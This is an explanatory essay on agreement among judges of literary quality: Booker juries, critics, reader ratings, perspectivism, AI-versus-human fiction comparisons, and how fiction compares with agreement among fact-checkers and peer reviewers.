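The judges of a literary prize all consider the same books, and they don't have to fill a magazine or predict sales. Juries would therefore be useful for measuring agreement among expert readers of novels if prizes published each judge's scores. Prizes usually announce only their lists and a winner, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from judges' recollections and studies of what happened to the winning books.

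### How the Booker jury decides

The Booker Prize, founded in Britain in 1969, goes each year to a novel in English. Gaby Wood, chief executive of the Booker Prize Foundation, says suggestions for judges come from the prize's staff, its advisory committee, past judges and others in the book world. Early panels often included novelists such as Saul Bellow and Angela Carter, and later ones had many politicians. Since 2016 Wood has looked for judges who are "creative peers" of the authors, and panels have included musicians, artists and a filmmaker as well as novelists and critics.

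She also wants the five judges' tastes to vary enough that every good book could have its ideal reader on the panel. If Booker judges disagree more than the writers who rated student stories, that may be partly because the organisers chose judges with different tastes.

Booker Prize judges read the submissions on their own and meet about once a month to discuss 20 or 30 of them. Jon Day, a 2016 judge, said in Literary Hub's *Inside the World of Judging the Man Booker Prize* that each judge read about 160 books between January and July. The panel then publishes a longlist, cuts it to a shortlist of about six, and picks a winner. The 2024 longlist had 13 titles, according to The Bookseller. The 2016 judges took ten hours to agree on their shortlist.

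Prize judges' opinions are independent only at the start. The 2016 panel agreed on a set of criteria at the beginning of the year. By the time a panel draws up its longlist, the judges have been influencing each other for months, so nobody can tell from the final decision how closely their first impressions matched.

### Disagreement behind a single winner

A jury can reach a clear verdict even when its members' rankings conflict. Suppose five judges are choosing between novels A, B and C. Two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. Three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C is the natural compromise, although only one judge ranks it first. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is −0.2, slightly below the zero expected by chance. The jury's announcement would have been the same if all five had ranked the novels identically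 with C first.

Judges disagree about whether discussion brings real agreement. Gaby Wood says they often change each other's minds. The critic James Wood, a former Booker judge, remembered the opposite in a 2008 *Guardian* article, quoted in Kenyon Review's *And As For Novelists…* (2008). Each judge talked about a favourite novel, but "no one switches sides". Another judge then phoned him and offered to vote for the novel he liked if he would vote for theirs. He says this kind of trading produced both the shortlist and the winner, and that every shortlist comes about the same way.

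Both are personal accounts, not measurements of agreement. Gaby Wood runs the prize and has an interest in making its discussions sound productive. James Wood can describe what happened on his own panel, but he offers no evidence about the others. If either is right, a verdict doesn't show that the judges agreed independently, and judges who trade votes may not agree at all.

Some judges also don't read every page. Ruth Rendell, who had 140 books to consider, admitted in the same article that she skipped parts. Disputes between judges sometimes become public, as in 2011, when Carmen Callil resigned from the jury of the Booker's international prize over its choice of Philip Roth.

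### Whether winners last longer than shortlisted books

Another way to test a jury is to see whether later readers value the same books. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, did this for 70 winning and shortlisted Booker novels from 1969 to the early 1980s. He had no sales figures, so he counted the editions of each novel that Amazon offered in July 2002. He treated editions published in the first ten years after the prize as a sign of commercial success, and those from years 11 to 20 as a sign of lasting quality.

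Winners had slightly more editions in the first ten years, but the estimated advantage was no larger than its standard error. In the second decade, three of 14 winners had more editions than their most reissued shortlisted rival, two tied with it, and nine had fewer. Ginsburgh concluded that winners and shortlisted books did not differ in quality.

The comparison is harsh on the juries because the winner has to beat whichever rival did best in hindsight. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) gives the counts for every book from 1969 to 1981, which allow a fairer test. Winners drawn by lot would have come out ahead in about two of the 13 years and tied in one or two. The juries' actual winners came out ahead in three and tied in two.

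The winners' advantage is clearer in the averages. Winners had an average of 4.1 later editions, compared with 2.7 for the other shortlisted books. Winners drawn by lot from the same lists would have averaged 3.0, and only one or two draws in a hundred would have given an average of at least 4.1. On this measure, the juries probably did better than chance.

The prize itself could have caused the difference. Ginsburgh assumed that buyers had forgotten about the prize after ten years, but Ginsburgh and Weyers point out that most covers mention it. The number of editions is also a crude guide to quality. Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, which a public vote in 2008 chose as the best Booker winner, had seven later editions, while Ian McEwan's *The Comfort of Strangers*, from the same shortlist, had nine. Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*, one of the winners that publishers and agents rejected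 in 2006 when the books were submitted in disguise, had no later editions.

Juries may still be much better at choosing a shortlist than at choosing a winner. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* reports that readers, teachers and scholars pay far more attention to shortlisted novels than to novels without nominations, although scholars have ignored some finalists and even some winners. Ginsburgh suspected that he might have found a difference if he had compared the winners with other books. This is another case of restriction of range, since six books picked from 160 probably differ much less in quality than the full 160. But shortlisting also brings publicity, which may explain some of the later attention.

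### Length and order

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with merit. *The rule of tome?* (2024) examined all the novels shortlisted for the Booker, the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction and the National Book Award for Fiction between 1963 and 2021, and found that longer novels were significantly more likely to win. The result held for both page count and length relative to the rest of the shortlist, and after controlling for the author's gender and the book's Goodreads rating.

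The paper argues that the effect is large enough to suggest that judges give too little weight to other signs of quality. Long novels may remind them of the classics, or judges may take length as a sign of effort. Judges who have to defend their choice in public may also feel safer with a big book.

Another possibility is that the longer novels really are better by the jury's standards. The Goodreads rating is a weak control for this, because it reflects how much readers enjoyed a book, and the Dutch survey found that readers separate enjoyment from literary quality. The tendency has exceptions, such as Samantha Harvey's *Orbital*, which won the Booker in 2024 and has only 136 pages, as Robert McCrum notes in *The Independent*.

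Music provides cleaner evidence that something irrelevant can affect an expert jury. Ginsburgh and Weyers describe a Belgian piano competition in which twelve finalists play over six evenings, in an order decided by lot. Across eleven competitions, pianists who played on the last three evenings took 28 of the 44 top-four places. The order was random, so talent should not differ between early and late performers. Ginsburgh suggests that the judges became less severe as they got used to the concerto, which was new to them as well as to the pianists. Booker judges also spread their reading over months, so they may judge a book differently in January than in July, but the Booker studies did not randomise the reading order.

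### Readers' reactions to prizewinners

A prize seems to make readers like a book less. Amanda Sharkey and Balázs Kovács analysed thousands of reader reviews of 32 pairs of books, each made up of an award winner and a shortlisted book. According to *Books rate more negatively after winning award, study finds* (2014), people who read a winning book after the award judged it more harshly than those who had read it before.

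When a novel's ratings drop after it wins a prize, the text has not changed, so the difference must come from the readers or their expectations. Before the prize, most of its readers are people who like that sort of novel. Afterwards, it attracts others with different tastes, and its popularity puts some people off. The drop therefore doesn't show that the jury chose badly.

In *A Matter of Taste*, Lagios and Méon (2024) estimated how the Booker Prize affects buyers' satisfaction, which they measured by the star ratings and tone of Amazon reviews. They used the sudden change in a book's standing when it wins to separate the effect of the prize from that of the book. The prize led people to buy the winner, but they enjoyed it less, which Lagios and Méon attribute to a difference between the jury's taste and the buyers'. Using a statistical model of demand, they put the loss at $70,039 a year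 in total, or 8% of the book's average price for each buyer.

The estimate is not very stable, since Lagios and Méon earlier estimated $135,000 a year but only 4% of the price. It also depends on putting a dollar value on reviewers' disappointment. The direction of the effect is easier to believe because it fits the ratings before and after awards. In *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, Lagios and Méon (2024) found a similar pattern in France, where winning the Goncourt, the country's main literary prize, increased a novel's sales but also made its Amazon reviews more likely to be negative.

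### Comparing one jury with another

The best test of agreement between juries would be to give two of them the same novels and count how many both shortlist. A small overlap could look like disagreement, so the table below shows how much overlap to expect when two five-judge juries read the same 160 novels and each shortlists the six with the highest average scores. It assumes that the judges score independently and that the scores are normally distributed.

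| Reliability of one judge | Novels on both shortlists, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 0.57 | 3.4 |

Agreement was 0.10 among students who rated short stories for course credit and 0.57 among professional writers who rated the same stories. For screenplay readers, the middle of the range was 0.33. Juries whose members agreed as much as those writers would still disagree about nearly half of their shortlists. Two shared novels out of six would be about ten times the overlap expected by chance.

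Real prizes rarely meet these conditions. In the years Ginsburgh studied, the Booker seems to have excluded Americans living in the United States, while the Pulitzer went only to American citizens, so the two juries could hardly have chosen the same book. Prizes that share a pool of novels often announce their winners months apart, so the second jury may follow the first or deliberately choose a different book.

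The Booker's history provides a rough substitute, because the panel changes every year. In Ginsburgh and Weyers's table, 12 authors account for 27 of the 69 places on the lists from 1969 to 1981. Iris Murdoch appears four times and Thomas Keneally three. That different juries chose the same authors suggests they shared some taste. But prolific authors had more chances, and later judges knew who had already made the list. The juries were also judging different novels, so the repetition is better evidence of agreement about authors than about particular books.

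### Critics

Newspaper critics write separate reviews and sign them, so their disagreements are public. Their opinions may not be independent, though, because a critic may have read other reviews, heard the publisher's claims or known the author's reputation before opening the book.

Even occasional imitation can make critics look much more consistent than they are. Suppose the verdicts of two critics would correlate at r if they worked alone, but the second simply repeats the first's verdict in a fraction c of cases. If both critics have the same spread of scores, the correlation becomes

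c + (1 − c)r

If the agreement between critics' own tastes is r = 0.2 and they copy a quarter of the time (c = 0.25), their apparent agreement is 0.40. Copying has doubled the apparent agreement without bringing their tastes any closer.

Marginal Revolution's *Amazon vs. expert reviews of a book* (2012) describes research at Harvard that found signs that reputation affects reviews. Professional critics and Amazon reviewers agreed in aggregate about the quality of books. But critics were more favourable to authors who had won prizes or attracted other press attention, while Amazon reviewers were more likely to praise first-time authors.

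Critics may like prizewinners because the prize influenced their judgment, or because they share the jury's taste and would have liked the books anyway. A researcher could test this by comparing reviews of the same book written before and after it won. The later reviews would be more favourable if critics followed the jury, but similar to the earlier ones if they only shared its taste. Amazon reviewers' preference for first-time authors fits either explanation.

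An author with a link to a newspaper or magazine was also about 25% more likely to get a review there, and the review was about 5% more favourable on average. This could be favouritism, or publications may employ writers whose books suit their critics' taste. In either case, editors choose which books to review and who reviews them, so even strong agreement among published reviews would not show how critics would judge books assigned to them at random.

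### Prizes, canons and reader ratings

The literary canon is the set of older works that schools, publishers and scholars keep in circulation. If ordinary readers favoured the same novels that appear in the canon and on prize lists, this would be some evidence of a shared standard. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) compared these kinds of recognition for 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They chose novels that many libraries held, so the collection includes both popular fiction and classics.

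The researchers labelled 618 novels canonical, using college reading lists, the Norton Anthology (a standard textbook of English and American literature) and the Penguin Classics series. Another 85 labels went to novels by Nobel laureates, 144 to novels longlisted for the Pulitzer or the National Book Award, and 228 to bestsellers. A novel could have several labels. They also split the collection at an average Goodreads rating of 3.8, with roughly half the novels on each side.

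They then trained a computer model to identify each category from features of the text, such as variety of vocabulary, difficulty of the sentences and changes in emotional tone. Its highest F1 score was 77%. This score combines the share of a category's novels that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The model usually had more trouble telling two categories of recognised novels apart than telling either from ordinary novels. Novels recognised in different ways therefore seem to share some features.

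Prize juries and Goodreads users don't reward all the same features. Bizzoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which award-winning books were harder to read than others, while easier books tended to have higher Goodreads ratings. The two groups could therefore rank the same novels differently even if each was consistent. Lagios and Méon found this kind of mismatch among Booker buyers.

Overlap between the lists is also weaker evidence of agreement about novels than it appears. Bizzoni and colleagues counted a novel in the collection as canonical if its author was in the Norton Anthology or was among those most often assigned in English courses. The Nobel, too, is a prize for an author rather than for a particular novel. A famous writer's weakest novel can therefore count as both canonical and Nobel-winning even if no teacher or judge ever praised it. The lists also influence each other,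 because a prize can lead teachers to assign a book and publishers to keep it in print.

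## Whether disagreement is error or difference of taste

Agreement coefficients count disagreement about a novel as error, whether the readers are judging the same quality imprecisely or want different things from a novel.

### Noise and taste

If disagreement is noise, every work has one underlying quality and each verdict is an imprecise measurement of it. Readers score a story too low when they are tired and too high when they are in a good mood. If enough people score it, these errors cancel and the average comes close to the true quality.

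If readers disagree because their tastes differ, each score can accurately report how good the story is for that reader, while the average may match no one's judgment. Suppose half of a panel gives a spare realistic story 9 and an ornate fantasy 3, and the other half gives the opposite scores. Both stories average 6. A bland story that everyone scores 6.5 then has the highest average, although every reader prefers one of the other two. A larger panel with the same split in taste would produce the same result.

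Research on writing advice gives some support to the view that disagreement is error. Rosenbusch and Korthals describe an experiment by Tankard and Hendrickson on the rule "show, don't tell". Readers found sentences that described the physical signs of a character's fear more engaging than sentences that simply stated the fear. If quality were entirely a matter of personal taste, no such rule should work for readers in general. Other advice has less support. Boyd and colleagues compared narrative structures in 60,000 works of fiction and found that none made a work more popular than the others.

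Rosenbusch and Korthals support the taste explanation by pointing out that one person can love a book as a child and loathe it a few years later. The book is the same, so the reader must have changed. Disagreement can also be partly error and partly taste. Readers may all dislike clumsy sentences but differ about romance, and an average of their ratings would capture the shared dislike but hide the difference.

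### Weak and strong perspectivism

Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Literary Quality*, contrast researchers who treat literary quality as completely subjective with those who look for one or two values that can stand in for an objective quality. In Rosenbusch and Korthals' summary of the paper's terms, strong perspectivism is the view that even a single score accurately measures a book's quality, but only for the reader who gave it. Weak perspectivism is the view that a book has an absolute quality and each score is a noisy measurement of it, so measuring it well may take many readers.

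Mild perspectivism falls between treating disagreement as error and treating it as a difference of taste. It holds that groups of similar readers, such as critics or lay readers, each have their own underlying score for a book, so researchers should average verdicts within a group but not across groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes this as the approach Bizzoni and colleagues propose.

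Mild perspectivism is easier to test than the other two, because averaging over a group removes most of the random error. If two groups' averages are both reliable and still differ, the groups have different tastes. By that test, the studies by Kaufman and colleagues found that students and published poets had clearly different tastes in poems, but that students and professional writers had much the same taste in short stories. Separate scores for each group would therefore be less useful for stories than for poems.

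### Asking the same reader twice

Comparing groups doesn't explain why two members of the same group disagree. Finding out requires each reader to judge the same story more than once, because their disagreement should recur if it comes from taste rather than random error.

Let S be the variance in scores that comes from shared taste, P the variance from private taste and E the variance from error, leaving out differences in leniency. Then

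correlation between two readers = S / (S + P + E)

correlation between one reader's two verdicts = (S + P) / (S + P + E)

The second correlation minus the first is the share of variance due to private taste, and 1 minus the second correlation is the share due to error. The table shows three possibilities for stories on which two readers' scores correlate at 0.2.

| Correlation between one reader's two verdicts | Shared taste | Private taste | Error | Part of the disagreement that is taste |
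|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A study in which everyone reads each story once would report the same coefficient, 0.2, in all three cases. None of the agreement figures for fiction above comes from readers who judged the same work twice, so we can't tell from them which row is closest to the truth.

Asking readers to score the same story twice would not fully settle whether their disagreement is error or taste. Readers who remember their first score may repeat it, so an error in that score would look like a stable taste. Waiting a year would reduce this problem, but by then a reader's taste may have changed. A second reading of a story is also a different experience from the first. A mystery, for example, has lost its surprise, so a lower score the second time is not a mistake.

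Some stable disagreement comes from how readers understand a story rather than from taste. The annotators who disagreed about whether Evan still had any money in the bicycle shop would probably disagree again, because they had filled a gap in the story differently. A reader who missed a narrator's irony may miss it again on rereading.

Researchers can also test this without asking anyone to reread, by using a reader's verdicts on some works to predict that reader's verdicts on others. If knowing how the reader departed from the average in the past improves the prediction, not all of the disagreement is random error. But this method can detect only tastes that carry over across works, so if a reader loves one novel because it is set in her home town, her score will look like error.

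### Shared and private taste in faces, art and jokes

Researchers have measured shared and private taste more thoroughly for things that people can judge in seconds. The standard reference for faces, a 2006 study by Hönekopp, attributed about half of the variance in attractiveness judgments to personal taste, according to *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026). The proportion depends on what people judge. Rosenbusch and Korthals cite work by Hehman and colleagues in which judgments of how happy a face looked depended largely on the face, while judgments of how creative it looked depended almost entirely on the viewer.

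People seem to agree less about artworks than about faces and landscapes. Higashi cites Vessel and colleagues (2018), among others, for this finding. Rosenbusch and Korthals, summarizing this research, report that judgments are also more personal for architecture and textiles than for nature scenes, and more personal for abstract art than for representational art. Stories are human artifacts too, so agreement about fiction might resemble agreement about paintings more than agreement about landscapes. The analogy is loose, because a story takes much longer to judge and is easier to misunderstand.

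Jokes are closer to fiction because they are texts. In 2022 Rosenbusch and colleagues found that differences between written jokes explained 5% to 9% of the variance in ratings, and differences between raters explained 30% to 38%. Higashi found similar results in a much larger collection, with ratings from 11,067 people who had each scored at least 50 of 150 jokes. The jokes explained 8% of the variance and 60% was unexplained, which leaves about 32% for the raters. These shares are close to those for books on Goodreads, and again it is unclear how much of the remainder is error and how much is difference of taste.

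### Repeat ratings outside fiction

Repeat ratings in a few of the datasets in Higashi's paper suggest that error is a large part of disagreement even when people have stable tastes. In one dataset, seven people rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces twice on a five-point scale. After each person's average and each face's average were removed, what remained of the first and second ratings correlated at only 0.12, so error accounted for about 88% of the remainder. Higashi attributes this high level of error to the coarse scale.

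These people still had private tastes. Higashi compared all 60 raters in the dataset and found that those who scored half of the faces similarly also scored the other half similarly, with a reliability of 0.975. The differences in taste were too small to see in one rating but clear across thousands. Nobody is likely to rate thousands of novels for an experiment, so similarly small differences in literary taste would be hard to detect.

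For smells, the same correlation was 0.31. Removing each person's average and each smell's average left about 68% of the variance in pleasantness ratings, so roughly 21% of the total variance was private taste (0.68 × 0.31) and 47% was error. The estimate is rough because only 20 of the 480 substances were repeated.

For visual art, disagreement splits more evenly between taste and error. In the XPASS-Vis dataset, 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated twelve artworks twice, and their two ratings correlated at about 0.60. The average rating of an artwork correlated at 0.48 with one person's ratings. With about a dozen ratings per artwork, this implies that two people's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.28. By the formulas above, shared taste would then account for 28% of the variance, private taste for 32% and error for 40%, so a little under half of the disagreement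 would be taste. This calculation assumes that the 0.60 excludes differences in how leniently people rate. It also ignores the possibility that people remembered their first ratings, which could have made them look more consistent than they were.

### How tastes differ

Higashi mainly asked what form differences in taste take. People may agree about what is good but weigh it differently, as when two readers both enjoy vivid characters but one cares about them far more. They may have opposite preferences, as when one reader likes the slow plots that most people dislike. Or they may like particular items for reasons that don't follow from any general preference.

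Whether readers differ only in emphasis or have opposite preferences affects how to interpret their average rating. If they differ only in how much they value vivid characters, making a story's characters more vivid raises the average and pleases every reader to some degree. If some readers prefer less vivid characters, the same change can raise the average while making the story worse for them.

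Higashi tested these possibilities on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total. The datasets covered faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, but not stories or novels. A statistical model estimated each person's preferences from some of their judgments, often as few as 20, then predicted the rest. Higashi compared three versions of the model. The first allowed only differences of emphasis, the second also allowed reversals, and the third added likings for particular items.

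Differences of emphasis were generally enough to explain disagreement about faces. In a set of attractiveness ratings by 2,501 people, the average rating correlated at 0.590 with one person's ratings. Using 20 of that person's own ratings raised the correlation to 0.622, and allowing for reversals of preference added almost nothing.

Reversed preferences mattered for artworks. Most of the 553 people in the main art dataset preferred figurative to abstract works, but 28% preferred abstract ones. Preferences ran continuously from strongly figurative to strongly abstract, with most people near the middle, so the 28% weren't a separate group. Personal ratings were also more useful for artworks than for faces. With 100 of them, the correlation rose from about 0.44 to 0.55, or to 0.58 if the model allowed for reversed preferences.

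Only 3% of the students in XPASS-Vis, who rated 2,345 of the same artworks, had preferences that ran against the majority's overall, compared with almost 10% of raters in the main dataset. Higashi could not tell whether culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale caused the difference. A measurement of private taste in fiction from one panel of readers may therefore not apply to another, even if both read the same stories.

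Jokes had the weakest shared preference, with a correlation of 0.34 between the average rating and one person's ratings. Using fifty of the person's own ratings as well raised the correlation to 0.40, so some of the disagreement about jokes is stable taste. Allowing for reversals, where one person likes what others dislike, improved the predictions by less than 0.01. People can therefore disagree a great deal about short texts without many detectable reversals. This evidence is weakened by Higashi's warning that the model for differences of emphasis can also account for some reversals.

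Higashi's results also pose a problem for mild perspectivism, which needs groups of readers with similar tastes. A person's estimated preferences in art were almost no help in predicting that person's age, sex or interest in art. If the same is true of taste in literature, averaging judgments separately for men and women, or for young and old, would leave most differences in taste within the groups.

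### Reader profiles and AI fiction

Marco and colleagues, by contrast, found two groups of readers who differed mainly in expertise. To explain why some studies find that AI writes better fiction than people and others find the reverse, they combined five datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total. One was HANNA, represented by ten crowdworkers. The table describes the other four.

| Texts | Readers | How often readers favoured AI |
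|---|---|---|
| 122 short film synopses | 68 business students | 58% |
| 65 stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | 10 creative writing students | 23% |
| 180 longer synopses, by the novelist Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13% |
| 48 stories from the Torrance Test study | 7 experts | 2% |

The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups by how much each reader's model relied on each feature.

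One group was mostly the business students and crowdworkers. Their preferences depended more on sentence complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading, and they seemed to like elaborate sentences as long as the text was easy to follow. The other group was mostly the literary experts, whose preferences depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and shifts in emotion. The creative writing students were split between the two.

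Marco and colleagues conclude that the conflicting results largely reflect real differences in what readers value. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the groups of readers largely divide by dataset, and each dataset had its own texts. Emotional tone varied much more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's (average variance 0.91 versus 0.36), so an expert who preferred Pron only for his ideas would look like a reader who values emotional variety. The business students might have looked like that too if they had judged the same texts.

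The studies differed in their writers as well as their readers. The business students compared a small language model with people who were not professional writers, while the experts compared larger models with Pron or with authors from *The New Yorker*. Readers with identical tastes could have favoured AI in the first case and people in the second. The choice of models also matters a great deal. In the comparison of pterodactyl stories, GPT-4 beat the human writers on most criteria, but readers favoured AI only 23% of the time because the AI stories also came from eleven other models.

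The measure of importance does not show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them can receive the same score for sentence length, so the method could put readers with opposite tastes in one group. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction of each group's preferences from the average features of the texts it tended to favour, which describes the group but not each of its members.

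Their conclusion may still be right. They cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which lay readers often preferred AI-generated poems to poems by canonical authors, including Shakespeare, so weak human writing can't explain every result in AI's favour. The comparison of MFA writers and college graduates by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon is better evidence, because the two groups read the same kinds of passages but had opposite preferences between human and prompted AI writing. Random error would have moved both groups towards an even split.

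## Agreement on fiction compared with factual and technical judgments

Agreement about fiction looks low compared with agreement about simple factual labels, but not compared with agreement among experts judging science. A survey of published figures by Spangher and colleagues lists a kappa of 0.88 for three annotators who marked whether an online post's author disclosed a medical condition. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers who researched the same news articles reached a kappa of 0.38. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewers judging scientific manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. MFA writers choosing the better of two literary passages agreed far more than those reviewers did.

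The table compares these figures with figures for other kinds of judgment. The figures for politicians' claims and medical trials also come from Spangher and colleagues' survey, and the figure for research reports comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). The figure for medical answers comes from the study of chatbots and spinal surgery described at the start.

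| Judgment | Raters per item | Kappa | Reliability of one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a post discloses the author's medical condition | 3 annotators | 0.88 | – |
| Truth of a politician's claim | 2 fact-checking outlets | 0.52 | – |
| Accuracy of a news article | 3 fact-checkers | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Better of two AI-written research reports | 3 experts | 0.43 | – |
| Risk of bias in a medical trial | 2 reviewers | 0.24–0.37 | – |
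| Accuracy of a chatbot's medical answer | 3 raters | – | 0.25 |
| Merit of a scientific manuscript | 2 or more reviewers | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Fiction: better of two passages | 3 MFA writers | 0.41–0.67 | – |
| Fiction: better of two passages | About 20 lay readers | 0.08–0.12 | – |
| Fiction: creativity of student stories | 10 professional writers | – | 0.57 |
| Fiction: six qualities of short stories | 3 crowdworkers | – | 0.11–0.30 |

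Figures in the same column are roughly comparable, but kappas are not comparable with the reliability of scores. By the formula given earlier for pass/fail verdicts, a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers corresponds to a kappa of 0.22 if each accepts half the manuscripts, and less if they accept fewer. The last column also mixes ICCs with correlations. The fact-checkers' 0.62 is a correlation, so differences in leniency don't affect it, and each of their scores is an average over seven questions. The crowdworkers' figures are for single questions, and differences in leniency lower them.

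### The limits of the survey

Spangher and colleagues compiled their figures for an October 2026 paper on which concepts language models can convey to one another in words. A language-model agent searched for published measurements of human agreement on each concept, and a second pass checked its citations against the papers. In the two largest groups of concepts, the agent found figures for 679 criteria, including qualities of stories, jokes, proofs and news articles. Spangher and colleagues classed 53% of the figures as low (below 0.40), 43% as moderate and 4% as high (0.80 or above).

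These percentages are a poor guide to how often people agree in general, because most of the studies match their criterion only loosely and the researchers reused some of them many times. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues' fourteen pass/fail tests of short stories account for 131 of the 357 low verdicts. If all verdicts based on that study were excluded, the low share would fall to about 45%.

Spangher and colleagues add that many of the studies measured agreement about a whole story, joke or manuscript, not about the specific criterion. The survey therefore can't show whether people agree more about specific criteria than about whole works. It is more useful for finding the original studies, which contain better evidence.

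### Fact-checkers

Facebook gave Allen and colleagues 207 articles, many of which its software had picked out as likely false or misleading. Three fact-checkers rated each article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with about 41% expected by chance. Their more detailed accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones. Facebook's selection probably lowered agreement, since it would have included few obviously sound articles.

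Fact-checkers seem to agree more about whether a claim is false than about how false it is. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and is the source of the 0.52 in the table. The two outlets agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less well on ambiguous statements. The figure covers only the statements that both outlets had checked, about one in ten.

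*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same outlets on statements Donald Trump made during his first presidency. The outlets agreed almost completely that the statements were false or misleading, but only moderately on how deceptive they were. The first result is weaker evidence of agreement because the *Post*'s database contained only statements the newspaper had already judged false or misleading.

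Differences between rating scales can also look like disagreements about facts. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had examined, and found identical ratings for 69.6%. The researchers read the 228 mismatches and attributed 98 to different rating systems, 59 to a difference in focus, 57 to claims that were similar but not the same, and 13 to one outlet being unable to reach a verdict. The remaining mismatch was a real conflict over whether "anyone" in a politician's column meant immigrants or all Americans.

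This probably overstates the agreement. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false". The researchers counted this as a difference in focus, because PolitiFact had given some weight to an increase in office budgets, but a stricter reader could call it a disagreement. The outlets also read each other's work, and at least one PolitiFact article cited Snopes's earlier check of the same claim.

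Laypeople's ratings, when averaged, are similar to fact-checkers' ratings, which is a better reason to think that fact-checkers are judging something real. Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening lines of the same articles. When people could see the publisher's name, the average rating from a politically balanced group of 22 laypeople correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. That is slightly higher than the correlation between individual fact-checkers, but the comparison favours the laypeople because they were compared with an average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's rating.

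In fiction and poetry, averaging novices' judgments does not reliably bring them close to experts' judgments. Students' averaged judgments were close to those of professional writers on short stories, but far from those of published poets on poems.

### Reviewers of scientific work

Peer reviewers, like fiction editors, give an overall verdict on whether a manuscript deserves publication. Bornmann and colleagues analysed 70 coefficients of agreement between reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer's scores was 0.34 when they allowed the true level of agreement to vary between studies, and 0.23 when they assumed it was the same in every study, which gives more weight to large studies.

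Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. The expected coefficient was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to be published only when their coefficients are high, and conclude that high coefficients are less credible than low ones. Studies of fiction could have the same bias, and many are smaller than these.

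Bornmann and colleagues found no higher agreement among reviewers in the natural sciences, even though researchers there share more theory and method. They cite Cole's view that every discipline lacks consensus about work at the research frontier. Reliability also differs little between fields in grant review. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research.

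The causes of this disagreement are hard to find. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether disagreement depended on the reviewers' experience and expertise, how similar the reviewers were, the research area and the depth of the review. Several factors had statistically significant effects, but most of the effects were small.

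How funders assign reviewers may matter more. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial by Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond in which a few expert readers each assessed every grant proposal in their subfield. Each proposal had 4.3 readers on average, and their ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. This is close to the 0.57 for professional writers, who also all read the same stories. Most peer reviewers, like script readers, each read different submissions, which may partly explain their lower reliability.

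Some researchers dispute that peer reviewers agree so little. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found that reviewers for a German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, but not about rejection, when the researchers measured agreement with an alternative to the usual kappa statistic. The paper recommends coefficients such as Gwet's, which can be high simply because most verdicts fall into one category.

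Others think disagreement can be healthy. Bornmann and colleagues quote Langfeldt's argument that a panel may disagree because its members hold a wide range of views on what makes research valuable. The Booker Prize's organisers make a similar case for choosing judges with different tastes.

But reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Spangher and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Baxt and colleagues in which 203 reviewers received a paper with planted errors, and 68% missed that its conclusions were unsupported. If one reviewer caught this problem and another missed it, their disagreement about the paper would come from the second reviewer's mistake.

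### Preferences between chatbot answers

Developers often ask people which of two AI-written answers is better. In the largest of these studies to report agreement corrected for chance, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. MFA writers comparing human-written passages with prompted AI passages had nearly the same kappa, 0.41.

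Studies of shorter answers usually report percent agreement, with figures ranging from 53% to 90%. Much of the variation comes from how the researchers treated ties, since allowing a tie gives annotators another way to differ. In *VisionArena* (2024), which collected conversations about images, experts agreed on 77% of comparisons without ties but on only 59% with them.

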